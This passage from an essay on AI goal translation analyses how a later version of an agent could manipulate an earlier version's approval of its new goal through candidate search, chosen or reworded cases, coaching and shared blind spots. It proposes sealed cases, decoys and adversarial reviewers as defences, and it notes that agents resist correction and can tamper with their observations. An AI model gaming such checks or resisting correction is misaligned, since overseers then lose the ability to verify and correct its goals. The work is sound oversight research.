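The ceiling's guarantee depends on which goal the agent repairs towards. If it always repairs towards the original, it has to translate that goal into its current model, and a mistaken translation will misdirect every repair. If it repairs towards the most recently approved version, the ceiling limits only how far the agent's goal can be from that version. The approved version could still move by 1% at each step, and after 50 steps even a perfect repair process would restore a goal that disagrees with the original on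 39% of verdicts.

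## How approval turns into rationalization, and how to prevent it

Comparing each translation with the original goal limits drift only if the earlier self would refuse a bad translation. If it would have approved whichever translation the designers offered, its approval is a rationalization, and the designers learn nothing from it. Most approvals fall somewhere between this extreme and a perfect test. A standard rule of probability shows how much one is worth:

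$$\text{odds after approval} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{approval} \mid \text{right translation})}{P(\text{approval} \mid \text{wrong translation})}$$

If the earlier self approves 95% of right translations and 5% of wrong ones, the fraction is 19, so its approval turns even odds that a translation is right into odds of 19 to 1. If it approves 95% of both, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same.

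The fraction can vary by error. An earlier self that reliably refuses to count nitrogen as carbon may still accept a rule that counts the wrong kind of crystal as diamond. Its approval is then good evidence that the translation avoids the first error, but no evidence that it avoids the second.

A later self that already pursues the translated goal has a reason to seek approval. Without saying anything false, it can try candidate translations until one passes, choose the cases, word them to suit its goal, or coach the earlier self.

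### Trying candidates until one passes

Suppose each wrong candidate has a 5% chance of passing, which is about the chance that a goal wrong on 1% of cases passes a check on 300 random cases. If the later self submits 50 independent wrong candidates, the chance that all of them fail is $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%, so the chance that at least one passes is about 92%.

Knowing that something passed is then almost useless. If one of the 50 candidates had been right, with a 95% chance of passing, the probability of at least one approval would have been 99.6%. The fraction has fallen from 19 to about 1.08. Even with the right candidate on the list, two or three of the 49 wrong ones would also pass on average, so a later self that tries candidates in random order and stops at the first success will end up with a wrong one about 65% of the time.

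The designers can make up for extra candidates with extra cases. Let $\varepsilon$ be the highest disagreement rate they will tolerate, and $\delta$ the risk they accept of approving something worse. A candidate whose rate is above $\varepsilon$ gets through $n$ random cases without a disagreement with a probability of at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is less than $e^{-\varepsilon n}$. The probability that at least one of $k$ such candidates gets through can't exceed the sum of their separate probabilities, so it is below $k e^{-\varepsilon n}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $n$ gives

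$$n = \frac{\ln(k/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, a single candidate needs 300 cases, as before. Choosing among 1,000 candidates takes $\ln(20{,}000)/0.01$, or about 990 cases. Every tenfold increase in candidates adds only about 230 cases. The candidates don't have to be independent, because the sum is an upper limit no matter how they are related.

$k$ is harder to determine. A later self that privately discarded 999 candidates before submitting the thousandth is hard to tell from one that had a single good idea. If the later self fits its translation to the verdicts by adjusting numbers, every setting it could have chosen counts as a candidate. Twenty adjustable numbers of 32 bits each have $2^{640}$ possible settings, so the formula requires about 44,700 cases. That is probably far more than necessary, since many settings give the same verdicts,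 but the designers can't easily tell how many cases would be enough.

### Choosing, wording and coaching

A later self that chooses the cases can get a bad translation approved on the first attempt. Suppose 950 of the 1,000 shared cases are neutral samples and the other 50 are ionized nitrogen. The six-electron rule for carbon is wrong about all 50. A random draw of 300 cases would miss all of them less than once in 50 million draws, but a later self that picks the cases can choose 300 neutral samples.

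The later self can also choose cases after seeing the verdicts. If six of 300 cases show a disagreement, it may look through those six records, find some sign of a faulty sensor in each, and ask the designers to drop them. Each request may be reasonable, but the result is biased because nobody looked for faults in the other 294 records.

Even if someone else chooses the cases, the later self may still control how the earlier self hears about them, and the order of presentation alone can matter. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), models from four open families judged pairs of answers, and each judge saw every pair in both orders. Reversing the order changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs. A contestant that could choose the order would win all of those pairs, and if it also won half of the others, it would win about 78% overall.

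The later self would have to know which order works, and it could find out by rehearsing on a spare copy of the earlier self. Restarting the copy from the same saved state for every question prevents coaching from carrying over between questions, but it also makes rehearsal more reliable, because the copy will probably answer the official question as it did in rehearsal. The designers should therefore keep all copies out of the later self's reach.

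Coaching changes the judge's opinion while leaving the question the same. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked fifteen language models to choose the better of two chatbot replies, then told them, without giving a reason, that the other reply was much better and that they should reconsider. Among the thirteen models that received this instruction in its intended form, the median model gave in 91.4% of the time. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that giving reasons also changes opinions. Reasons written by a language model for or against an answer to a commonsense question changed how plausible both people and other models found that answer.

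Coaching is mainly a danger for agents that judge by reading and reasoning, because an earlier self that looks up a number for each state can't give in to pressure. An agent that reasons might hold its goal more firmly than Wu's models held an opinion about two replies they had just read. But the designers can't assume this, and any lesson about new concepts gives the teacher another chance to influence the verdict.

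### When both selves share a blind spot

An approval can also be empty even when everyone is honest. Suppose both selves in practice identify diamond by looking for a clear crystal that scratches glass. Moissanite, a compound of silicon and carbon, passes the same test. If 3% of the jars contain moissanite, both selves will be wrong about those jars, yet they may agree on all 300 cases. The 1% limit on how often they disagree is still correct, but it doesn't measure how often they are both wrong.

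This is likely to happen because the later self inherits so much from the earlier one, including sensors, training data and habits of recognition. Studies of language models as judges suggest that the earlier self may also extend its preference for itself to the later one. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, had 12 models that can process images score one another's captions. After adjusting for how strict each judge was and how good each model's captions were, they found that all 12 favoured their own captions. One model, LLaVA-1.5, also favoured the captions of the other two LLaVA models in the study, both its successors.

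*Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges similarly favour models trained on data derived from the judges' own outputs. In one such setting, the bias averaged 19.3% on the paper's measure, compared with 8.9% when the training data came from a different model in the same series as the judge.

The study by Awuni and colleagues comes closest to the case of an earlier self judging a later one, because no judge rated its own answers. Each judge rated answers from a different model in its own family and from models in the other families. A judge may prefer its own family's answers because they are better, so the researchers compared how different judges rated the same answers. Judges from all four families supported their own family's answers more than the other judges did, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

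Familiarity seems to explain much of this. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to that judge, per word fragment, and adjusting for predictability reduced the family effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues note that this association doesn't prove causation. If familiarity does cause the effect, an earlier self might favour a plan partly because the later self still writes as it does.

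Other research suggests that the bias is smaller than it once appeared. A judge that can't solve a problem may choose its own wrong answer because it is guessing. To separate guessing from favouritism, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, set a baseline by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded this baseline. That excess was real in some models, particularly larger ones, but most of the apparent self-preference came from judges that couldn't identify the better answer.

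In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style by having ten models each choose 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200. The models then scored one another's choices without knowing which model had made them. They showed no reliable self-preference after the analysis controlled for the quality of the choices and how harshly each model judged.

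These results are compatible if judges lean slightly towards familiar prose and often guess when they are unsure. Guessing is probably the bigger problem for the designers, which is another reason to have the earlier self report its uncertainty with each verdict. The percentages don't carry over to a translated goal, because no judge in these studies had gone through a change of world-model, and the judges rated answers or story ideas, not outcomes. An agent with an explicit utility function has no preference for familiar prose, although it can share a faulty sensor with its successor.

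### Reasons that follow the verdict

The designers may not be able to recognize a rationalized approval by asking the earlier self to explain it, because people can give convincing reasons for choices they never made. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), 120 people looked at 15 pairs of photographed faces and pointed to the one they found more attractive in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

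Participants noticed the swap at the time in only 46 of 354 trials (13%). Including swaps they reported in an interview afterwards raised the figure to at most 26%. Independent raters found no difference in confidence, detail or emotion between the reasons for swapped choices and the reasons for real ones. Some people mentioned features that only the rejected face had. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had originally chosen, so people sometimes still gave their true reason after the swap.

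Wu repeated the experiment with 50 people who were comparing chatbot replies, the kind of judgment that developers use to train language models. The participants noticed 9% of the 200 swaps. People may notice more swaps than these figures show, since the pupil measurements in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* suggest that some people register a swap without reporting it. But that would be of little help to designers, who have only the reported reasons to work with.

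Wu also told the fifteen language models, without any pressure, that they had chosen the reply they had rejected. Nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, but the models' original reasons were still in the conversation. When the first answer contained only the choice, four models became significantly easier to mislead. DeepSeek-R1 went from accepting 1.5% of the false statements to 51.7%. Six models still rejected almost all the false statements without the reasons.

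A model may even explain a choice that didn't exist until someone asked about it. In an experiment in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), language models had to report a secret choice they had supposedly made earlier in a game. If no choice was on record, the models produced one when asked, and their later explanations followed that choice. If the researchers had put both a choice and a reason into the record beforehand, the models recovered that reason. The later explanation can sound equally good in both cases, but it corresponds to an earlier reason only in the second.

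Reading the model's working helps, though not completely. *Lie to Me* (2026) gave 12 reasoning models questions that contained a hint towards an answer and measured how often they acknowledged the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, depending on the model. A simple keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the models' working but only about 28.6% of their final answers. So designers who read only the final explanation will often miss what influenced a verdict. (A model's reasoning might also reflect a hint without mentioning it, so a missing acknowledgement doesn't prove that the explanation is false.)

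*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) examines cases where a model has settled on an answer before it writes out any reasoning. The researchers pushed models towards a wrong answer by altering their internal activity. According to the paper, a model may then state false premises that support the answer, or state true premises and draw a conclusion that doesn't follow from them. Designers could look for both flaws in an earlier self's explanation. Finding either would be a warning, but a sound argument doesn't show that the earlier self used it to reach its verdict.

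### A defence of rationalization

Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, argues that inventing reasons after the fact can be useful. People often act from habit, instinct or custom, then invent and adopt beliefs and desires that would have made the action sensible. Cushman calls the result a useful fiction. No such reasoning produced the action, but habits and customs often contain information that conscious reasoning lacks, and the invented reasons make that information available for planning.

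For example, a cook who has always soaked cassava because her mother did may conclude that she does it to remove something harmful. That was never her reason, but raw cassava does contain compounds that release cyanide.

Something similar could happen to a trained agent. Suppose the diamond agent's stated goal mentions only diamond, but its training rewarded clear stones and it learned to leave cloudy ones behind. The later self may look back at this behaviour and conclude that it valued clarity. The stated goal doesn't mention clarity, but a goal that includes it may be closer to what the builders wanted. Cushman connects rationalization with inverse reinforcement learning, the method of inferring a goal from behaviour, and in this case the two would be nearly the same.

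However, this defence works only if the behaviour contains information. The custom of soaking cassava presumably survived because people who followed it stayed healthy, and thousands of training rewards shaped the agent's habit of leaving cloudy stones. A newly proposed translation has no such history. If the earlier self would have found equally good reasons for any other translation, its reasons contain no information about the old goal. So the later self may rationalize its old behaviour to generate candidates such as "clear diamond", as long as the designers include them in $k$, but approval must be based on something else, such as the earlier self's recorded verdicts on cloudy stones.

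Critics doubt Cushman's defence of rationalization even for people. Thomas and Sarnecka object that rationalization sometimes improves decisions by making beliefs less accurate, and *Rationalization and self-sabotage* (2020) argues that it typically adds errors to the picture of the world that people need for planning. The agent that heated graphite to make diamond faces this danger, since its later self could decide that it had always wanted hot graphite.

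Altay and Mercier (2020) think that rationalizations mainly protect a person's reputation, because other people hold us accountable for what we do. If the same is true of agents trained on human approval, an earlier self that knows the designers will read its reasons may give the most respectable ones. This is a reason to rely on the earlier self's verdicts about cases and to use its stated reasons only to find more cases to test.

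### Recording verdicts first and sealing some of them

The first safeguard is to collect the earlier self's verdicts before any candidate translation exists. Nobody knows yet which answers would favour which translation, so nobody can word the questions to suit one. The designers should store the earlier self's reasons with the verdicts, since some of Wu's models could be misled about their choices only when their reasons were missing. They can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the record, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single verdict.

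Some cases will come up only after a candidate translation exists. The designers can at least get the earlier self's verdict on these cases before the later self sees them.

The designers should then seal part of the record. A later self that can see every verdict can write a translation with exceptions, such as "count atoms with six electrons, except in samples 14, 92 and 207". That translation will match every verdict the later self has seen and be as wrong as before about everything else. If the designers seal 300 randomly drawn cases and use them only once, on one final candidate, the single-candidate limit of 1% applies again. The limit holds even if the later self tried $2^{640}$ candidates on the open cases, because none of those trials involved the sealed ones.

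If the candidate fails and the later self submits another, the designers have to count both. With 600 sealed cases, they can test up to 20 submissions with less than a 5% risk of approving one that is wrong on more than 1% of cases. The later self may revise its translation after each failure, provided it learns only that it failed. If it also learns which of the 600 cases caused the failure, there are up to 600 possible next candidates and 360,000 possible candidates after that, far more than the 20 the test allows.

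### A case-picker who gains from refusal

Sealed random cases can support a statistical limit on the error rate, but they will probably miss rare errors. To find those, the designers need a person or system that searches for them and that should be rewarded when the earlier self refuses approval. An opponent who wants the six-electron rule to fail would soon try a sample of ionized nitrogen, which can have six electrons without being carbon and which the later self would never suggest.

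The opponent also has an incentive to cheat, by getting the earlier self to refuse correct translations. It could describe a case confusingly or coach the earlier self to distrust every new idea. The designers should let the opponent choose the cases but have someone else describe them. They can also retest each refusal with a fresh copy of the earlier self and a different description, and reward the opponent only if the refusal stands. If the opponent earns 10 points for a refusal that stands and loses 1 point for any other challenge, it gains on average from every challenge with more than a 1 in 11 chance of success. It will then pursue unlikely errors without submitting cases at random.

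An opponent built from the same model as the later self may have the same blind spot. Awuni and colleagues found that changing which model families were on the judging panel changed 18.5% of the outcomes relative to a balanced panel. Koyama and colleagues found that a combination of several models showed less favouritism than single judges and was about as good at the task. The designers might use opponents from different developers, with different sensors where possible, although several opponents can still overlook the same thing.

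### Hiding the favourite

If the earlier self only assigns values to cases, it never sees the translated goal and can't favour it. If it judges a plan or a labelling rule, it learns something about the proposed translation, so it matters whether it knows whose translation it is.

Chae and colleagues measured this directly in a second experiment. They told the judges that a set of story ingredients was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", and the label was sometimes false. On a 7-point scale, the average score was about 4.9 with the first label and 4.5 with the second, regardless of who had actually made the selection. All ten judges gave higher scores with the first label. If approval had required a 4.7, the average selection would have passed with the first label but not with the second.

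When the judges rated research proposals instead, labeling a proposal as their own raised its overall score by about 0.2 points on a 10-point scale but slightly lowered its feasibility score. So labeling a goal "this is what you will become" could affect an earlier self's verdict, and the designers can't be sure in which direction. Chae and colleagues leave open whether hiding the source reliably removes the bias in other settings.

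Designers who want a fresh verdict on a recorded case should also hide the old verdict. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (2025) reports that a language model tends to stick to an earlier answer it can see, but only if the answer is presented as its own. When the researchers attributed the answer to another model, the model being tested changed its answer 33.2% of the time, about as often as when the earlier answer was hidden (31.3%).

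The people running the check can give the earlier self several candidate translations in random order, without names, and have one neutral writer describe them all in the same format. Otherwise, a familiar style might reveal a candidate's source or attract approval by itself. The people running the check also should not know which candidate the later self prefers. They have to decide whether a small mismatch counts as a disagreement and whether a strange record shows a sensor fault, and they can easily be more lenient with the candidate they expect to win.

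### Planting wrong translations

Designers can test most directly whether the earlier self would approve any translation, right or wrong, by offering it some that they know are wrong. They mix these decoys with the real candidate and put them all through the same check. If the earlier self approves most of the decoys, its approval of the real candidate is a rationalization, and the designers can tell this without knowing how it arose.

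Suppose they plant 20 independent decoys and the earlier self refuses them all. The calculation for a clean sample of cases also gives the upper limit on $m$, the rate at which it misses errors of that kind:

$$m = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.14$$

If the earlier self rejects all 20 decoys, it may still miss up to 14% of such errors, at 95% confidence. To lower this limit to 5%, it would have to reject 59 decoys without a miss. If it approves one of the 20, the limit rises to about 22%.

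An earlier self that refuses everything would also refuse all 20 decoys, so the designers also need to test it on translations they know are right, such as the original goal with every value doubled, or the corridor goal with the positions numbered from the other end. If the earlier self approves 95% of these and at most 14% of the wrong ones, its approval multiplies the odds that a translation is right by at least about 7. This is useful evidence, though much weaker than the factor of 19 in the first example.

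The calculation applies only to errors that resemble the decoys. Almost any check would reject a goal of collecting sand, so an earlier self that refuses 20 such goals might still miss a confusion between protons and electrons. If the check uses 300 random cases, a decoy that is wrong on 10% of cases has almost no chance of passing, while one that is wrong on 1% passes about 5% of the time. The decoys should therefore include errors as small as those the designers worry about. Good sources include past mistakes by similar agents and candidates that the later self tried and rejected.

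Decoys can also reveal a blind spot that both selves share, if someone outside the system suspects it. A jeweller with an instrument that distinguishes moissanite from diamond could write a decoy translation that counts both as diamond. If the earlier self approves it, the designers know they can't use the two selves' agreement about a clear crystal to determine whether it is moissanite, and they can have the jeweller test the jars.

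## What the earlier self's verdict should decide

Suppose tests with decoys show that an earlier self approves 95% of right translations and 14% of wrong ones. It has now judged the real candidate, and the designers have to decide how to use its answer. They could give the earlier self a veto, so that no translation it rejects goes ahead. They could treat its answer as evidence and weigh it against what else they know. Or they could treat a rejection as an alarm that stops the change until someone else has looked into it.

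### A veto, evidence or an alarm

If the earlier self has a veto, its refusal permanently rules out that candidate translation. Its approval lets the translation go ahead, although the designers can still reject it for other reasons. The designers also need a rule for silence. If silence blocks the change, the agent will hardly ever adopt a new goal, because a better world-model nearly always describes some cases that the old one can't. If silence counts as consent, the veto protects only the cases the old one can describe. The more likely error is losing a good translation. The earlier self will refuse 5% of the right ones, and no argument can reverse those refusals.

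If the designers treat the verdict as evidence, an approval multiplies the odds that the translation is right by about 7, as before. A refusal divides them by 0.86/0.05, or about 17. Silence leaves them unchanged, provided that right and wrong translations are equally likely to produce it. Suppose adopting a wrong translation is 20 times as bad as rejecting a right one, so the designers want odds of at least 20 to 1. If the odds start even, an approval raises them only to about 7 to 1, which isn't enough. But if the engineers already put the odds at 400 to 1, a refusal reduces them only to about 23 to 1, and the designers will still adopt the translation.

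That is reasonable if 400 to 1 was a reasonable estimate, but the later self probably supplied much of the physics behind it. If the later self can persuade the engineers to accept such high odds, the earlier self's refusal won't change their decision. Using the verdict this way therefore makes it more likely that a wrong translation goes ahead despite a correct refusal.

If the verdict serves as an alarm, a refusal brings in a reviewer, an approval lets the other checks continue, and silence brings in the reviewer only if the agent is about to do something important in a case nobody has judged. But most alarms may be false. If 99 of every 100 proposed translations are right, the earlier self will refuse about six right ones for every wrong one it catches. A reviewer who has dismissed six alarms in a row may dismiss the seventh without reading it. The alarm also doesn't catch wrong translations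 that the earlier self approves, so the designers should send the reviewer a random sample of approvals too.

### The case for a veto

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives the best formal reason to let the earlier self's standard decide. In one example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and earns a reward for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible value.

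Whether the agent uses the bug depends on how it evaluates the future. If it rates future events by the utility function it will have then, the replacement looks perfect, and it stops caring about chess. If it rates them by its present utility function but ignores how the change would affect its behaviour, it has no preference and may damage itself by accident. If it uses its present utility function and also predicts how its changed self would act, it doesn't use the bug, because a successor that is content with every position will play worse chess.

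Everitt and colleagues call the last of these agents realistic. Let $h$ be a history of actions and observations, and let $Q_1(h, a)$ be the total future value that the agent expects from taking action $a$ after $h$, rated by its original utility function. Let $\pi_1$ be its original policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, and $\pi_t$ whatever policy it has changed itself into by time $t$. If the original policy was optimal, then for every history the agent actually reaches,

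$$Q_1(h, \pi_t(h)) = Q_1(h, \pi_1(h))$$

However often the agent rewrites itself, its later choices will be as good by the original standard as the original policy's would have been. The proof works one step at a time. If a proposed successor would choose badly after some possible observation, the agent expects less value from adopting it than from keeping its present policy, so it rejects the successor.

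The theorem assumes that the agent knows how each change would affect its behaviour, and that it has a single set of beliefs about which observations follow which actions. The agent can update these beliefs as it learns but can't replace them, and they must give every possible observation a nonzero probability. Most importantly for translated goals, the utility function rates histories of actions and observations, so it isn't defined in terms of atoms or positions in a corridor.

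Such a utility function therefore stays defined when the world-model changes, but only because it avoids the terms that change. The diamond agent's utility function instead rates states of the old model, though the designers could use the formula for the earlier self's verdict on a shared case to convert it into a function of histories. With suitable scaling, the theorem would then apply wherever the formula gives an answer. The formula gives none for records that are impossible under the old model, and those may be the records that led the agent to change its model. Its answers keep the old model's mistakes, such as the corridor agent's miscount of its positions. The theorem also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with its observations. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic chess agent might still rewrite the chessboard program to report wins.

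So the result supports asking the earlier self rather than the later one, because a later self that rates a translation by the translated goal resembles the agent that was happy to return 1. The result doesn't show that the earlier self can recognize a good translation of its goal.

Wrongly approving a translated goal is probably much worse than wrongly refusing one. Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent will resist its designers if they try to correct a badly specified utility function. An agent that has adopted a wrong translated goal would resist correction in the same way, so a wrong approval may be permanent. A wrong refusal usually just causes a delay, because the designers can submit a better candidate.

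The same warning is a reason not to give the running agent the veto. A running agent with the right to refuse changes to its goal will also refuse its designers' corrections, and it may be able to enforce that refusal. A saved copy in an isolated environment can refuse but has no way to enforce its refusal.

### When the goal rests on a mistake

The earlier self may also refuse a translation because it believes something that the new model has shown to be false. Suppose an agent looks after the health of 1,000 people who live beside a marsh. In its old model, fever comes from foul air, and each person who sleeps in foul air has a 10% chance of falling ill in a season. Its new model traces the fever to a parasite that mosquitoes carry. The town can afford either charcoal filters, which would remove the smell from half the houses, or bed nets:

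| Plan | People sleeping in foul air | Fever cases, old model | Fever cases, new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | 500 | 50 | 100 |
| Bed nets | 1,000 | 100 | 20 |

Suppose the old goal was to minimize fever cases, and the later self, pursuing its translated goal, plans to buy nets. If the designers ask the earlier self to forecast the results, it will wrongly expect 50 more cases than with filters and refuse, even though its values are fine. The designers can find this out by leaving the forecast to someone else and asking the earlier self whether it would rather see 20 people ill or 100.

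The refusal is harder to interpret if the builders believed the old theory so firmly that they wrote the goal as "as few people as possible sleeping in foul air". The earlier self will then prefer the filters even after it sees the true number of fever cases. It is applying its goal correctly, and a translation that counts infections does differ from that goal. If the earlier self had a veto, the town would keep buying filters, and 80 more people would fall ill every season.

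Here the designers can ask the earlier self whether it would still want clean air if foul air harmed nobody. If it has stored its reasons, it may say no, because the point was to prevent fever. If its utility function contains only a number for foul air, it will say yes, and only its builders can explain why they put the number there. They may say that people also dislike the smell, in which case the translated goal should give clean air some weight apart from preventing fever.

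This way of setting aside a refusal is open to abuse. A later self that wants to be rid of the diamond goal could claim that the earlier self valued carbon only because it thought atoms were indivisible. The designers should make the later self name the false belief, then check whether a fresh copy of the earlier self still refuses when it supposes that belief is false. If the copy still wants diamond after supposing that atoms have parts, the earlier self didn't want diamond because it thought atoms were indivisible. Reasons recorded before the change are more trustworthy than reasons the earlier self gives once the argument has begun.

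### When people's values change

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, fears that an AI will keep serving values that people no longer hold. His proposed AI learns a model of each person and has the modelled people rate possible futures. It models people as they are now, because an AI that relied on the ratings of future people could do well by making them easier to please. But he expects people to become richer, better educated and more intelligent, and their values to change as they do. He says we would consider it a catastrophe if AI systems then ran the world by our old values, and asks whether anyone would want the prejudices of past centuries to govern the world today.

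Hibbard's solution is for the AI to relearn people's values periodically and redefine its utility function accordingly. The AI uses its current function to judge every plan between updates, but not to decide whether to accept an update. Hibbard notes that the proofs that agents keep their goals don't apply, because the design prescribes the update, rather than leaving it to the agent. Everitt and colleagues warn that if learning changes an agent's utility function, a realistic agent will have an incentive to stop itself from learning. Their analysis suggests that the updates are safe only if the agent can't remove them.

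Hibbard's worry is a good reason not to let an earlier self rule forever, but it concerns a different kind of change from the discovery of nuclei. If the diamond agent's owners decide they would rather have graphite, the earlier self can understand the new goal using its old model. It will and should refuse that goal, since graphite isn't diamond, but its refusal is no evidence that the owners are wrong to change their minds. If the owners still want diamond and the agent discovers nuclei, the earlier self's refusal of a translated goal may reveal a mistake in the translation.

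When both changes happen together, the designers should take them one at a time. Suppose the people beside the marsh learn about mosquitoes and also come to care about the birds there. The later self proposes a goal of preventing infections without draining the marsh. If the earlier self refuses, nobody can tell which part it objects to. The designers should first ask it about preventing infections, then add the protection of the marsh as a revision authorized by the people who want it.

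The line isn't always this clear, because learning new facts can change what people value. Some of the old prejudices Hibbard has in mind presumably rested on false beliefs about their targets. Even so, the designers can record who authorized each change. If they pass off a new human preference as a translation, the earlier self will be approving or refusing the wrong thing.

### The comparison with advance directives

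People face a related conflict when they write an advance directive, a document that sets out what medical care they want if they can no longer decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes a woman who identifies with her intellect and asks that nobody prolong her life if she develops dementia. She later develops it, no longer minds, and enjoys gardening and music.

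In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, the philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1986) considers two reasons for respecting people's decisions about their lives. If the reason is that people generally know what is good for them, an old directive is weak evidence, because its author had never experienced the circumstances it covers. If it is that people should be able to shape their lives by their own values, a directive refusing treatment binds even when the patient now pleads for it. Dworkin holds the second view and admits that its consequences are austere. He says we may be unable to refuse such a plea, but granting it would violate the patient's autonomy.

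The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser disagrees. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), she argues that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death if the patient can still enjoy life and take part in it. One reason she gives for limiting directives, in her slides *Advance Care Planning*, is that people are poor at predicting what life with dementia will be like. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018), she adds the duty to protect people with disabilities.

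Neither Dworkin's main argument nor Dresser's applies well to an AI agent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Dworkin gives the earlier self authority because it had a capacity for autonomy that the later self has lost. An agent that has discovered nuclei has not lost that capacity, and it knows more than before. Dresser's argument depends on the patient's present interests. The later agent may be content to fill a warehouse with nitrogen, but that gives its designers no reason to accept nitrogen unless the agent's own welfare matters.

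Dworkin's conditions on a binding directive are more useful. He requires a past decision that the patient actually made with the present situation in mind, not a guess at what would have suited the patient's character. The designers could likewise let a refusal stop a change only if the earlier self actually judged the case. Dworkin also holds that a directive lapses if its author changed his mind while competent. A Jehovah's Witness who signed a refusal of blood transfusions but asks for one at the last moment should get it if his mind is sound, but not if he is deranged. For an agent, this means a correction its designers tested and approved before the change of model replaces any older verdict that conflicts with it.

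Philosophers also disagree about the standpoint from which to judge what is good for a person. Some define a person's good as what she would want for herself if she were fully informed. Rosati (1995) objects to this in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*. As Norlin (1995) summarizes it, Rosati's first argument is that a person's good has to connect with what she cares about, and the fully informed version of her, acting as her adviser, may care about other things. For example, the adviser of a tactless person needs empathy to understand how she hurts her friends. If the tactless person has no empathy, she may not care about what the adviser wants for her. Norlin replies that this argument applies only to advisers who know everything, and that Rosati might accept an adviser who knew as much as the person herself could know.

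Like the adviser, the later self understands the new cases but may not care about the same things as the earlier self. Before the change, the designers can ask the earlier self whose judgment or which tests it would accept on cases it can't describe. The diamond agent might accept whatever burns to a gas that clouds limewater, but not whatever its later self calls carbon. If it later gives no verdict on a black powder, the designers can use a test it accepted in advance. The test result is weaker than a verdict on the powder, because the agent may have accepted the test without foreseeing that anything like carbon-14 would pass it.

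In *Internalism and Prudential Value*, Hawkins (2019) argues that the best choice for a person can be one she doesn't now want to make. She imagines Martha, an artist whose best work draws on her spells of depression. A drug would end the depression and allow her a wonderful life, but as a somewhat different and less creative person. Martha may know all this and still not want the drug. On Hawkins's account, her reluctance doesn't show that taking it would be a mistake, because what counts is the good she would find in her life afterwards.

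This is a strong argument against giving the earlier self a veto when the agent's goal is Martha's welfare and its later self has discovered that people can flourish in ways its old model couldn't represent. The argument doesn't support a later self that wants to count electrons, because later satisfaction can't turn nitrogen into diamond.

### What to do with each verdict

A refusal from the earlier self is best treated as an alarm by default, because it can come from a bad translation, a bad forecast or a false belief behind the goal, and a reviewer can often find out which by asking a few more questions. A veto would reject good translations along with bad ones. But as with a veto, neither the later self nor anyone who has heard only its side of the argument should be able to switch the alarm off. For steps that can't be undone, such as deleting the saved copies, an unexplained refusal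 should block the change. For other decisions, the reviewer can treat the verdict as evidence.

While the translation is stopped for review, the agent can keep using its new model of physics for predictions, as long as it acts only in cases that the earlier self has judged or where the remaining candidate translations agree.

The later self should have a say too, but an unequal one. If it already pursues the translated goal, its approval is worth almost nothing. Its objections are worth more, since it may know of a case that the old model can't describe and the overseers haven't thought of. The overseers can also be wrong, especially if the later self has explained the new model to them. A reviewer could use this table, in which the first three columns give each party's answer to a proposed translation:

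| Earlier self | Later self | Human overseers | Likely explanations | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves | Approves | Approve | The translation is right, or all three share a blind spot | Adopt it for the kinds of case tested, and keep the saved copies |
| Approves | Approves | Refuse | The overseers know something the sensors miss, or their own values have changed | Don't adopt it. Add the missing cases, or make the new preference a separate revision |
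| Approves | Objects | Approve | The new model reveals a bad case, or the later self already has another goal | Ask for a concrete case and have someone else verify it |
| Refuses | Approves | Approve | The earlier self has a false belief, or the later self has persuaded the overseers | Pause. Ask the earlier self about outcomes, then ask it to suppose the belief false. Use a reviewer who hasn't heard the later self's case |
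| Refuses | Approves | Refuse | The translation is probably wrong | Reject it, and count it as a submission when setting the number of test cases |
| Refuses | Objects | Approve | The overseers have misunderstood the translation, or they want a new goal | Reject it as a translation. If they want a new goal, record it as their decision |
| Silent | Approves | Approve | The case lies outside the old model | Use a test the earlier self accepted in advance, or the rules for silent cases. Begin with steps that people can undo |
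| Silent | Approves | Disagree among themselves | The old goal may never have settled the case | Avoid the case if possible. Otherwise have the overseers decide, and record it as their decision |
| Changes its answer with the wording | Any answer | Any answer | Someone has coached it, or the old terms don't fit | Discard the verdict, question a fresh copy, and treat the case as silent if the answers still vary |
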